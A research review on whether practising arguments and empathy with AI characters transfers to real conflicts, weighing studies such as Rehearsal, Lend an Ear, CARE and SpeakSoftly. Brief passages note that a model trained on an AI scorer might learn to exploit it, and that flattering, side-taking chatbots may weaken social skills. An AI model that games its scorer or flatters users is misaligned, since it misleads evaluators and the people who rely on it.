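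However, agreement between the experts and the AI scorer cannot show that the score predicts anything outside the chat. Suppose Ruth types "I can see why that matters to you, Leo. Shall we take a vote?" The experts and the scorer might all give her a 3. They would be right about the transcript, but she might still lose her temper when her sister criticises her at Christmas. Because the scorer's formula was learned from the experts, it may also miss whatever they overlook. If the scorer is later used to train a model, that model might learn to exploit it.

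Globerson and colleagues recognise that reports from managers or teachers would be the most reliable check, but consider them largely impractical because of the time they take and the privacy concerns. Instead they had Gemini, Google's own model, play participants at a set skill level, 100 times per level, and checked whether the AI scorer could recover the level. Errors were smaller with steering than without. But Gemini played the participant and the teammates and also did the scoring, all from the same rubric, so this check can expose a faulty scoring procedure but provides no information about how people behave. Google's Elidan and Haramaty (2026) write in *Towards developing future-ready skills with generative AI* that they still have to study whether skills transfer from the simulation to real human interactions.

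### Would Ruth treat her sister as she treats Leo?

The best evidence that behaviour with AI characters carries over to people comes from a study of leadership. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had 249 people each lead six human teams and six AI teams through puzzles. Each team member held different clues, which the leader had to draw out and combine. Half of the leaders started with the human teams and half with the AI teams.

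Leaders' average scores on the two tests correlated at 0.67. Since both scores contain error, Weidmann and colleagues also estimated how high the correlation would be without it. The usual correction is

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

and the corrected figure was 0.81. Part of this reflects being good at puzzles or fast at typing. After they allowed for such skills, the observed correlation was 0.52 and the corrected one 0.69. That is a strong result, and it makes it hard to dismiss AI characters as a mere video game. The corrected figures describe the underlying abilities, though, and a researcher who wants to predict how someone will do from a single test has to work with the lower ones.

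Nobody in those puzzles was angry, and the followers had every reason to help. The clearest difference between human and AI teams was that leaders who expressed more positive feeling got better results from human teams but not from AI teams. The ability to read emotions also predicted success slightly better with people (0.45) than with AI (0.37), although that gap could be due to chance. A quarrel depends on feelings much more than a puzzle does, so the correlation for conflict could easily be lower.

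The PISA evidence is more modest. Some students did the computer tasks and then worked face to face with another person, speaking freely while independent observers rated them. The OECD (2017) reported that the computer scores were a "moderately good predictor" of those ratings and correlated moderately with teachers' opinions of the students' collaboration skills. In *The assessment of collaborative problem solving in PISA 2015*, Mustafić, Greiff and colleagues (2020) replaced the computer characters with real students in a study of 386 people. Performance did not differ significantly, though students took more actions with a human partner. But the human partners also had to choose their replies from a list, which removed most of the difference between a person and a scripted character.

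People change their behaviour when they think they are dealing with a machine. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), human players who faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI made opening offers that averaged 3.33 points to the first and 2.39 to the second, or 28% less. Vantage participants knew their teammates were AI.

A shift like this doesn't ruin a test if everyone shifts by the same amount. If all participants were one level blunter with Leo than with a colleague, the best of them would still score highest. But the ranking can be wrong if people shift by different amounts. One person might be patient with Leo because nothing he says can hurt her, yet lose her temper with her sister. Another might be gentle with everyone she knows but curt with Leo because he has no feelings to spare. We can't tell from an average difference in bargaining offers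 how common such people are. According to *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026), the evidence is mixed on whether people negotiate with AI as they do with people.

Fear is probably the hardest thing to reproduce. Participants in *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) objected that the AI made no allowance for people who "panic, shut down, or freeze" under pressure. Ruth might do well with Leo and still freeze at Christmas lunch. In the version of Vantage for business students, the steering model has instructions to ease off when a student seems frustrated or overloaded. This is considerate, but it ends the test at about the point where a real argument gets difficult.

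### A study that would test the link

A direct test would have the same people argue with AI characters and with actors. Each participant could have three arguments of each kind, in random order, over similar disputes. Some of the disputes should be personal, and in some the other side should refuse to give way. Coders who don't know which transcripts involve AI would score them all. For the next three months, a flatmate, partner or colleague would report on how the participant handled particular conflicts, and the participant would keep a diary.

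With about 220 people, a correlation of 0.5 would have a margin of error of about ±0.1. The researchers should also check whether the AI test predicts those later conflicts better than a questionnaire and a vocabulary test, since a fluent writer may look skilled in any transcript. Buhrmester and colleagues collected ratings from roommates in the 1980s, so reports from people close to the participants can be collected in a study, though they may be impractical for every school in a country.

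Even if people who do well with AI characters also do well with humans, a trial of an assistant can't rely on that correlation alone, because training could raise one score without the other. Someone who has spent three months talking to an assistant may only have learned how to talk to AI. If she did better with AI characters but still argued with her sister as she always had, researchers who tested her only with AI characters would wrongly conclude that the assistant had worked. To rule this out, they would have to randomly assign people to use an assistant or not, test everyone with both AI characters and actors, and see whether the gains match.

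Not everyone would need to argue with an actor. In the trial of 800 people, a randomly chosen fifth could argue with actors as well as with AI characters, which would take 80 hours of acting instead of 400. Vaccaro and Curhan suggest a similar approach for negotiation research, using a smaller number of conversations with people to correct findings from a large number between AI agents. A fifth of the sample would be too few people to detect a d of 0.2 from the arguments with actors alone, but enough to reveal a large gain with Leo that disappears when users argue with a person.

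## Does practising with AI help people in a later argument without it?

Shaikh and colleagues built Rehearsal, a program for practising arguments, and then had people argue with a human without using it. This is the closest existing model of an unaided test for conflict.

### Twenty messages with a researcher

Forty adults in the United States took part online. They all watched a four-minute video about the Interests-Rights-Power scheme, which distinguishes between discussing what each side needs, appealing to rules, and making threats. They also had a written summary with examples. A randomly chosen half then practised with Rehearsal on up to three invented disputes, while the other half went straight to the test.

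In Rehearsal, the user argues by text with a character played by GPT-4. Suppose Ruth uses it to practise her quarrel with Callum. The character opens angrily, and she types that he has been taking advantage of her for weeks. The program labels her message as competitive and shows her alternatives, such as asking how he thinks they should split the bill. Each alternative has a score for how likely it is to make the quarrel worse, and Ruth can press a button to see how the character might reply to each. The program also asks her to name the strategy behind the character's messages.

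After the training, everyone took a short quiz and then entered a chat room to argue about a dispute they had not practised. They knew the other person was human and that their task was to resolve the conflict. Each side sent ten messages. The opponent was one of the paper's authors, who did not know which participants had practised. The author opened with a hostile message, retaliated against competitive messages, and gave way when a participant kept cooperating.

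| Messages per person | Practised with Rehearsal | Video and summary only | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | 3.0 | 1.5 | under 0.001 |
| Proposal | 2.9 | 1.5 | about 0.001 |
| Power | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.028 |
| Rights | almost 0 | 0.5 | 0.043 |

Here p is how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. People who had practised also exchanged facts less often (p = 0.031). The groups did not differ detectably in positive expectations, concessions or remarks about procedure.

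These differences are big but imprecisely estimated. With 20 people in each group, the reported test statistics imply a d of about 1.2 for Interests and 0.7 for Power, but the true d could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.9 for Interests and from 0.1 to 1.4 for Power. Shaikh and colleagues compared eight strategies, and a strict correction for that many tests would require a p below about 0.006. Only Interests and Proposal meet that threshold. The experiment therefore shows fairly convincingly that practice led people to ask about needs and suggest solutions, but the evidence that it stopped them making threats is weaker.

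The practice group averaged 13.8 out of 20 on the quiz, and the comparison group averaged 11.3. The groups did not differ significantly on either half of the quiz, and Shaikh and colleagues conclude that Rehearsal builds "street knowledge" more than "book knowledge". That may be right, but the difference in recognising strategies from a list had a p-value of 0.053, and 40 people are too few to rule out a moderate gain in quiz scores.

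The test came minutes after the practice, so it doesn't show whether anyone would argue differently a month later. It was also in writing, which gave people time to compose themselves, and the opponent was a stranger rather than someone they lived with. The opponent followed the same theory as the practice characters, under which cooperation eventually works, whereas Ruth could ask Callum what he needs four times and still get nowhere.

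The comparison group had no practice. If its members had role-played with each other for the same length of time, they might have improved just as much. One member said they had trouble imagining using the strategies, and suspected that people who try them end up sounding like "brainwashed robots". Practising a few times with a friend might have helped with that too.

### Why a plain chatbot made a poor opponent

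When Shaikh and colleagues simply told GPT-4 to play the other side of a conflict, it gave in too soon. It offered solutions even when the user had suggested none, so almost any approach could appear to work.

They corrected this in two steps. First, the program chooses the character's next strategy before writing a message that fits it. Second, it scores each possible exchange from 1, most likely to escalate the conflict, to 5, least likely. The character starts at 1, and earlier scores stay in the model's instructions so that the character's mood does not swing from one message to the next. With strategy planning alone, the character still yielded early, while scoring alone left it angry whatever the user did. With both, it yielded after the user had made several cooperative moves.

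Two researchers from the team ranked replies from the different versions by how well they matched what an expert trainer might say, without knowing which version produced each one. A version that always came first would score 1. The full version and plain GPT-4 scored about the same in the first three turns of a conversation (0.58 and 0.60), but in the last three messages the full version scored 0.82 and plain GPT-4 scored 0.29. A developer who tried out a practice opponent for only a couple of messages could easily miss the problem.

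Newer models may take longer to give in than GPT-4 did. Shaikh and colleagues also tested only the full version on learners, so they did not measure how much people lose by practising with an opponent who gives in. But if Ruth's threats worked on a simulated Callum, she might well try them on the real one.

### Coaching people to comfort someone

A much larger experiment, Lend an Ear, tested a related skill, comforting someone in distress. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 US adults hold three four-minute text conversations with AI characters who had, for example, lost a job or a parent. Between conversations, participants got no coaching, two short videos by a human expert, feedback from an AI coach, or both the videos and the feedback.

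An AI scorer rated each conversation on six behaviours, such as acknowledging feelings and not giving unrequested advice. Kumar and colleagues compared scores from the first conversation with the average of the other two. They then used the Reliable Change Index to count the people whose scores changed by more than measurement error would explain.

| Training | Reliably improved | Reliably declined | Average effect, in standard deviations |
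|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 1.6% | (comparison) |
| Videos | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0.55 |
| AI coach | 21.6% | 0.4% | 0.98 |
| Both | 26.3% | 0.4% | 1.26 |

The average effect was very large, at nearly one standard deviation, yet almost four in five people with the AI coach did not reliably improve. Some of them may have learned something the index could not detect, because four minutes of chat is a noisy sample of anyone's behaviour.

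The coach and the scorer were both GPT-4o and used the same six behaviours, so conversations scored higher for doing what the coach taught. To check the scores against human judgement, Kumar and colleagues asked 150 other people to read pairs of conversations and pick the one that would make someone feel more heard. When the scores differed by five points, readers chose the higher-scoring conversation 73% of the time. The coach raised scores by 2.9 points on average. Kumar and colleagues say that readers would choose the higher-scoring conversation about two thirds of the time with a gain of this size, but the curve they fitted to the choices gives about 58%. Human readers therefore do see an improvement, but a smaller one than the effect in standard deviations suggests.

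Participants' opinions of their own empathy barely predicted how they behaved. Questionnaires about their general empathy explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their scores, and ratings of the conversation they had just finished explained at most 2.7%. After a conversation, 87% said they had shown "quite a bit" or "very much" that they understood the other person, but the scorer found that only 9% had done so effectively.

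Lend an Ear also shows how hard it is to stop people from using AI during an online test. Kumar and colleagues excluded 26 people who admitted using AI to complete the study. Software for detecting AI-written text flagged 6% to 14% of a sample of participants' conversations, depending on the group. Such software makes mistakes, but some participants may have used AI without saying so.

The session took about 20 minutes, and every partner was an AI character, none of whom was angry with the participant. If Ruth needs to acknowledge her sister's feelings at Christmas, she will have to do it while her sister is criticising her, which is much harder than consoling a stranger about a lost promotion.

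### Practice without feedback

Lend an Ear's comparison group also practised with AI characters, and hardly anyone improved. A trial of a counselling program called CARE suggests that practice without feedback can even make people worse. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) recruited 94 novice counsellors in the US and UK. Each had three text chats with AI patients: a ten-minute first test, 20 minutes of practice and a ten-minute final test. During the practice chat, a randomly chosen half could see AI feedback on each of their messages, with an explanation and a better alternative where the message fell short.

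The share of messages showing strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points among people who practised without feedback and rose by 5.4 points among those who practised with it. The rise could be due to chance, but chance would very rarely produce a gap as large as the 15 points between the groups (d = 0.72).

The results for other skills are less clear. The feedback group asked better questions and more often reflected back what the patient had said, while the other group did not significantly improve at either. But when Louie and colleagues compared the two groups' changes directly, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Both groups reduced their unhelpful suggestions by nearly the same amount.

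Louie and colleagues offer a persuasive explanation. The AI patients reacted sceptically to suggestions, so people learned to make fewer of them even without feedback. The patients responded the same way to empathetic and cold messages, so people without feedback gradually stopped trying to be empathetic. If that is right, people learn to do what the character's reactions reward, and practising arguments with a character that responds no better to being understood will teach users not to try to understand the other person.

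The group that practised without feedback also became more confident in its listening and questioning, by 0.36 points on an eight-point scale, although its empathy declined. If Louie and colleagues had measured only confidence, practice alone would have looked like a success.

Like Lend an Ear, CARE tested people with AI characters in the same session, which lasted 75 minutes. It had no group without AI, so it shows what feedback adds to practice, but not whether either kind of training works better than reading a book. Feedback may not always matter this much. *FaciliTrain* (2026), a pilot of a voice-based program for people learning to lead group discussions, found that participants learned techniques about equally well with AI feedback and by practising on their own. Because the study was a pilot, this is weak evidence that feedback makes no difference.

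### Tests with human partners

The study of SOPHIE, a program for clinicians, comes closer to what Ruth faces at lunch than those of CARE or Lend an Ear, because participants were tested by speaking with a person. Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care*, had 51 clinicians and students talk by video with an actor playing a patient with advanced cancer. Everyone watched an instructional video, then one group practised with an AI patient that gave feedback while the other read a paper on the same skills. Afterwards everyone talked with the actor again, about a different case. The actor and four other people rated each conversation without knowing who had practised with AI.

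The AI group's overall score rose from 0.52 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reading group's rose from 0.59 to 0.65, a difference in gains of d = 0.92. But the groups finished almost level, and much of the AI group's larger gain could come from its lower start, since people who do badly on a first test partly through bad luck tend to do better on the next one anyway. For one skill, involving patients in decisions, Haut and colleagues compared only people with similar starting scores, and the AI group still gained more (d = 0.65). Practice with AI therefore probably helped, though by less than a d of 0.92.

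The test took place within the same hour as the training. The actors played frightened patients, who were not accusing the clinician of anything.

Even without any coaching, chatting with an AI can affect how people talk in a later argument. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students discussed whether economic growth helps the environment. Each student first chatted with a bot that agreed with everything they said, one that opposed everything, or a balanced one. They then argued by text for about ten minutes with a research assistant who disagreed with them. Students who had talked to the agreeing bot openly agreed with the research assistant in 49% of exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced bot and 31% after the opposing one. Open disagreement was about equally common in all three groups.

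A tough practice opponent may be more realistic, but half an hour with one might leave Ruth more combative when she meets Callum. The result is tentative, because the 502 exchanges that Song and colleagues analysed came from only 83 people. Saying "good point" more often is also not the same as handling a disagreement well. The opposing bot also led more people to change their stance on the question, 59% against 31% with the balanced bot.

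### Feeling ready for a negotiation

Studies of AI practice for negotiations and couples' quarrels often end before participants have to negotiate or quarrel. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* compared three ways of preparing 267 people: Trucey (an AI coach built on Jeanne Brett's model of negotiation), ordinary ChatGPT, and a handbook. *AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026) reports that Trucey reduced fear more than ChatGPT did (d = 0.27). But handbook readers felt more empowered than users of either AI (d = 0.40) and found the handbook easier to use. In interviews, participants said they had wanted an overview of the whole approach first, but Trucey gave its guidance piece by piece.

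This is a reason not to assume that a chatbot works better than a handbook, but it does not show that the handbook's readers would have negotiated better. People in Rehearsal's comparison group, who had only watched the video and read the summary, felt prepared but then found the live argument unexpectedly difficult. Feeling empowered may be a poor proxy for what someone does when a manager says no.

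Another study, *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), used a conflict very like Ruth's, a simulated quarrel between roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Thirty-eight students prepared for it by talking to an AI or a human mediator for eight to ten minutes. The main survey outcomes included trust in the mediator, confidence, and how prepared the students felt to understand the other side.

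ConflictLens, a program for couples, has even less evidence. Users upload screenshots of a real quarrel, and the program estimates both partners' conflict styles. It then generates a new argument between two people with those styles, in which the user labels hurtful behaviour and tries better replies. In *ConflictLens* (Chun, Zhang and Xia, 2025), three relationship experts each tried the program for half an hour, using a scene from a reality television show. They liked it and found the dialogue realistic, but the same experts had advised on its design, and no couples took part.

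### After the first session

Rehearsal, Lend an Ear, CARE's first trial and SOPHIE all tested people in the same session as their training. Training spread over several weeks is closer to how people use an assistant.

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 students for five weeks as they used a spoken version of CARE in a graduate psychotherapy course. After each practice session, the software randomly picked one of four ways for the student to review it. Students gave the highest ratings to AI feedback combined with reviewing particular remarks. They rated its educational value at 5.90 out of 7, compared with 4.61 for general reflection without feedback.

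In the next practice session, however, students who had just done the top-rated activity asked fewer strong questions. Such a mismatch makes session ratings a doubtful guide to later competence. This result could be due to chance, because the study tested four skills and the drop was barely distinguishable from no effect. Louie and colleagues suggest that students may have been trying approaches that the scoring did not cover. The next session was also with an AI patient, so the study does not show whether the students' conversations with people changed.

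Noora is a training program for autistic people who find empathetic replies difficult. Stanford (2025) describes a trial with 30 participants, half of whom were assigned to answer ten practice statements a day, five days a week, for four weeks, while the others waited. The team wanted to know whether any improvement would carry over to conversations with people, and PsyPost reports that face-to-face communication did improve. A month of repeated practice seems more likely to form a habit than 20 minutes on a single afternoon. But Noora teaches single replies to statements, which is very different from keeping one's temper through an argument.

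The longest follow-up comes from a study of NegotiAge, which trains caregivers to negotiate. According to Tavus, a company that promotes AI for negotiation training, 74% of participants said three months later that they had used their skills as caregivers, and 42% said they had used them elsewhere in their lives. That suggests people remember the training and think it relevant. It doesn't show that their negotiations went any better, and the figures mean little unless we know how many untrained caregivers would say they had negotiated in the same way.

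Adding a second argument three months after the first would make Rehearsal's design much more informative, but the study would need many more than 40 people. If the effect on threats had halved by then, to a d of about 0.36, researchers would need roughly 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

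## Does help during an argument build the skill or replace it?

Rehearsal prepares people for an argument while they are calm. In *SpeakSoftly*, Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026) focused on what they saw as the harder problem, which is how people act once they are angry. They interviewed nine people who had tried communication techniques in quarrels with a partner. Several had become too angry to use them, and some had resorted to insults or threats to break up. Chan and colleagues therefore built a program that helps during the argument by holding back an aggressive text message and suggesting another wording.

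Help of this kind could make people better or worse at handling conflict later. Suppose Ruth uses such a program for six months, and it stops her from sending something cruel fifty times. She may begin to notice cruel sentences before she types them and no longer need the program. Or she may get used to typing whatever she likes because the program will catch it, and so have six months' less practice at stopping herself when she next argues with someone in person.

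Chan and colleagues expect help during an argument to build the skill. On their account, the warning prompts the user to reword the message, the calmer conversation that follows is the reward, and with enough repetition rewording becomes a habit. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) review research on learning that gives some reason to expect help to replace the skill instead. Skills last when people have worked to acquire them, so an assistant that supplies a finished answer can take away the work that teaches them. Asking how to approach a problem leaves most of that work to the learner.

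*In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in Science by the social psychologist Anat Perry, makes the related argument that we get useful feedback when friends and relatives disagree with us or take offence. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," Perry says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Someone who gets flattery from a chatbot instead will know less about how to get on with people. Myra Cheng, who studies flattering chatbots, also worries that AI makes friction too easy to avoid and will weaken people's social skills, according to Stanford University (2026).

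Perry criticizes flattery, and a program that objects to Ruth's messages hardly flatters her. But it does remove some friction. If Ruth calls Callum a freeloader and he ignores her for two days, she learns the consequences of using that word. If the program stops the message, she doesn't. Still, people can learn little from friction. When Callum shut his door that Sunday, Ruth learned that she had upset him, but not what she should have said.

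### A message held back

SpeakSoftly follows psychologist Marshall Rosenberg's Nonviolent Communication method, which has four steps: describe what happened without judging it, name a feeling, name the need behind it, and make a specific request. When a user presses send, a language model checks the message for judgements, labels, commands and accusations. If it finds any, the program holds the message back, and the user can rewrite it or press "skip" to send it unchanged.

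The program has three modes. The Basic Reminder shows only a fixed warning, "Verbal aggression detected". The Neutral Guide suggests a new wording in a robotic tone, and users can press a button for an analysis of what each partner feels and needs. The Empathetic Guide does the same in a warm tone and rewards each rewritten message with a thumbs up and points. If Ruth typed "You're a freeloader", a suggestion in Rosenberg's style might be: "The bill has gone up by a third since September. I'm worried, because I need to be sure I can pay my rent. Can we look at it together tonight?"

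In the laboratory phase, 31 people with an average age of 24 argued with their partners by text. They had four conversations over eight days, with a one-day break between sessions. Each conversation lasted up to 16 minutes and dealt with a moderately intense disagreement. One had no help, and the other three each used a different mode. Participants rated each conversation afterward on seven-point scales. The table gives the median ratings, and an asterisk marks those that differed from the ratings without help by a statistically significant amount.

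| What participants rated | No help | Basic Reminder | Neutral Guide | Empathetic Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How they communicated | 5.00 | 5.29 | 5.71* | 5.71* |
| Reflection and empathy | 5.17 | 5.50 | 5.83 | 6.00* |
| Change in the relationship | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.67* | 5.67* |

The Empathetic Guide also did better than the Basic Reminder on the first two measures, so an interruption seems to help more when it comes with a friendly suggestion.

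However, these are all session ratings. The program stored every message, so Chan and colleagues could have counted insults, but their results on aggression come from asking participants about it. Participants knew which mode they were using, and people who have just received a thumbs up may judge their own behaviour favourably. They were also generous raters, giving every version, including the one that did nothing, a median of 5 out of 7 for effectiveness.

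In the field phase, couples could use the program whenever a real conflict arose over the next four weeks. Seven couples used all three modes. Chan and colleagues reported no significance tests for such a small group, and this phase included no conversations without help for comparison. Participants rated these conflicts as slightly more intense than the laboratory ones. Some now preferred the Neutral Guide because they had no patience for the longer, warmer text while angry. Couples could choose not to use the program for sensitive quarrels, so the worst ones may be missing from the data.

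In interviews, several participants described becoming more careful with words in daily life. One remembered the phrases the program had flagged, and avoided them in later conflicts, as we would expect if the help were teaching something. Another said that tips from social media wore off after a couple of days, whereas the program "keeps reminding me" after every slip. Chan and colleagues treat that as a sign of a new habit, but it could equally describe someone who behaves well only as long as the reminders continue. None of the program's modes gave less help as users improved, so nobody had to manage with less.

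### Why taking turns cannot show lasting learning

Having every couple try every mode compares the modes efficiently, because each couple serves as its own comparison group. But the comparison works only if the effect of one mode has worn off before the next begins. Chan and colleagues scheduled the one-day breaks for this reason and call them a "washout".

Imagine a simpler study in which each couple has one conversation with help and one without, and half of the couples have help first. Couples score 5.0 before they have had any help, and help adds 0.7. If the benefit is gone by the next conversation, every couple's two scores differ by 0.7. If the benefit lasts in full, the couples who had help first score 5.7 both times, so the average difference across all couples is only 0.35. The study would therefore make help look half as effective when its benefit lasts as when it disappears.

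Chan and colleagues also infer from the interviews that the program has "short-term carryover effects". If they are right, the breaks did not fully remove the effects of earlier use, which makes the comparison between modes less reliable than it looks. If the breaks did remove those effects, the benefit had mostly gone within a day or two. The questionnaire results can't show which happened. To find out, researchers would need to compare couples who had used the program with couples who never had, at a time when neither group had access to it.

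### Taking the AI away

Researchers have run this kind of experiment on schoolwork. One group works with an AI assistant for a while and then loses it, while a comparison group never has it. Both groups then take a test without help. People are expected to do worse when they lose a tool that supplies answers, so the researchers check whether they also do worse than people who never had it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) used the design in three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first experiment, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and participants had three more problems to do alone. The comparison group did the same 15 problems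 without AI. Everyone saw the correct solution after a mistake and could skip any problem without losing money.

The second experiment repeated this with some corrections, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows how people did on the last three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | d | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
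| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, where people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a short test given before the AI appeared, and they gave the comparison group its own sidebar, which also disappeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance. For fractions, a d of about −0.2 is therefore the better estimate.

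Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After a run of instant answers, ordinary work may feel slow. And people who never struggle with a problem don't find out that they could have solved it.

Not every experiment finds that AI help harms later performance. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports on a board game in which players try to hold as many of the 64 discs as they can. Players with AI advice finished with 27.3 discs, and players without it finished with 21.5. When the advised players later played alone, they averaged 0.25 discs more than the others (d = 0.08), which could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a d of roughly −0.2 to 0.35, so the advice may have done slight harm or some good.

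### People who ask for help and people who don't

Perhaps the effect depends on how people use an assistant. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, using logic puzzles in which participants put six objects in order by following five rules. The 124 people in the analysis first solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes. For the next 20 minutes, they were randomly assigned to work either without AI or with an AI that revealed the correct position of one object per request. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 of a point in one AI group and 0.18 in the other. Finally, everyone worked alone again.

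Wu and colleagues measured skill as the number of objects placed correctly per minute. It rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. We would expect that order if help replaces learning, but the evidence is weak. The study used a one-sided test with a lenient threshold, and chance alone would produce a gap at least as big as the one between no help and cheap help, in either direction, about 20% of the time. In the final phase the groups were about equally accurate. The clearest difference was in speed. People who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had received none.

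Wu and colleagues also compared people who had asked for help with people who hadn't. In the final phase, those who had asked placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute and the others placed 3.86. But people weren't randomly assigned to ask for help, and someone who finds the puzzles confusing will probably ask for more help and also do worse at the end.

People who spent a larger share of the middle phase working before they asked for help improved more, while the number of times they asked made no detectable difference. Wu and colleagues controlled for how well people did at the start, but they acknowledge that this is still only an association. People who persist longer before asking might have learned faster anyway.

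Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Among people with access to AI, the 61% who said they had used it mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had used it for hints solved 76%, and those who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. The comparison group solved 77%. Yet the people who ignored the AI had worked through the problems by themselves, much as the comparison group had. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, which three easy questions beforehand didn't reveal. Lower ability or motivation may also explain part of the low score among people who took answers.

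Maier and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly varying something that changes how people use an assistant. In their experiment, 704 people practised fractions and then took an unaided test. Those with an assistant got guidance by default and a full solution only if they asked for one. A random subset of them saw feedback between problems on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full solution and multiplied the odds of a correct test answer by 1.51, which would raise a score of 60% to about 69%. Offering people more points for doing the work themselves had no detectable effect on either outcome.

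This is better evidence that how people use an assistant affects what they learn. The feedback may have worked partly by making people try harder in general, so the gain may not all come from asking for fewer solutions.

### From fractions to quarrels

The harm would carry over to conflict only if Ruth learned about quarrelling much as people learn fractions, by trying and then finding out whether she was right. Liu and colleagues' participants saw the correct solution after every mistake, but nobody shows Ruth the message she should have sent to Callum. In the counselling and empathy experiments, people who practised without feedback improved little or got worse. If Ruth learns very little from the quarrels she handles alone, she can't lose much learning when an assistant takes over some of them.

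The assistant would also have to do the part that Ruth needs to practise. With fractions, working out the answer is nearly the whole skill. In a quarrel, she has to notice that she is about to be cruel, calm down, work out what she wants and find words for it. SpeakSoftly always notices for her. Its suggestions might teach her plenty of better wordings that she never uses at Christmas lunch, because SpeakSoftly isn't there to warn her that she needs one.

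Liu and colleagues' participants used AI for 10 to 15 minutes, then immediately took a test on the same kind of problem. Ruth has been dealing with arguments since childhood, so 15 minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to weaken her ability to handle them, though months of use might. Maier and colleagues cite a study of experienced doctors who had used AI for months to look for growths in the bowel. When they worked without it, they found fewer growths than they had before they started using it. The study was observational, so something else that changed during that time may explain the drop.

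Motivation differs too. Participants could skip a fraction problem without consequence, whereas Ruth has to go on living with Callum. But of all the outcomes in these experiments, skipping most resembles something people do in a conflict. If quick answers make slow work feel harder, Ruth may have less patience for a third conversation about the electricity bill.

An assistant could also give Ruth less practice at handling conflict by reducing the time she spends with other people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. Most participants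 used AI mainly for productivity, so even help with spreadsheets may displace some of the contact that teaches people to get along. The researchers did not measure how participants handled conflict, and more time with people could also lead to more quarrels.

SpeakSoftly would suit a removal experiment on conflict itself. Researchers could randomly assign couples to use it or ordinary messaging for two months, then film all the couples arguing face to face without it. A third group could use SpeakSoftly but try their own rewording before seeing a suggestion. Wu and colleagues recommend a similar design, with a first attempt followed by partial hints. If the third group argued better than the couples who got suggestions immediately, that would be good evidence that the effort matters in conflict as well.

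### Using the assistant less

If help works as a temporary support, people should come to need less of it. *From Content to Strategy* (Wan and Hwang, 2026) found some sign of this in interviews with 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle other people. In close relationships, they mostly wanted an analysis of the situation and a strategy, and preferred to write their own messages. About half thought AI had really helped their relationships, and they tended to use it less over time. The other half saw little or no effect, and most of them wanted to keep using it, partly for emotional support.

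One reason people gave for cutting back was that they had learned from the AI and could now manage alone. Jimmy, a 27-year-old technician, said he had absorbed its lessons and could "handle similar situations" on his own. Maggie, a teacher, had noticed that the AI always showed understanding before it made suggestions, and had started doing the same with people. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), young adults in the United States also said they had learned from repeated use to soften a disagreement or begin with their own feelings.

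The other reason was worry about becoming dependent. Some people had noticed that the AI gave them a lot of positive feedback, so they limited their use. That may be sensible, but it isn't evidence that they had learned anything.

Use can also fall because people have less to ask about. Jimmy credited AI with helping him get together with his girlfriend, and someone in a happy relationship has fewer quarrels to bring to a chatbot. Wan and Hwang relied on what people remembered in a single interview and did not watch anyone argue. Coco, another teacher, seemed unsure what she had learned. She said she sounded like a good communicator with AI but wondered whether she would still be one if she stopped using it.

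## Does an assistant that takes the user's side make conflicts harder to mend?

Some of the people Wan and Hwang interviewed used AI less because it kept giving them positive feedback. That was reasonable if such feedback changes how people behave after a quarrel. When an assistant tells Ruth that Callum is at fault, she has less reason to apologise, and a quarrel that an apology would have ended may continue until he moves out.

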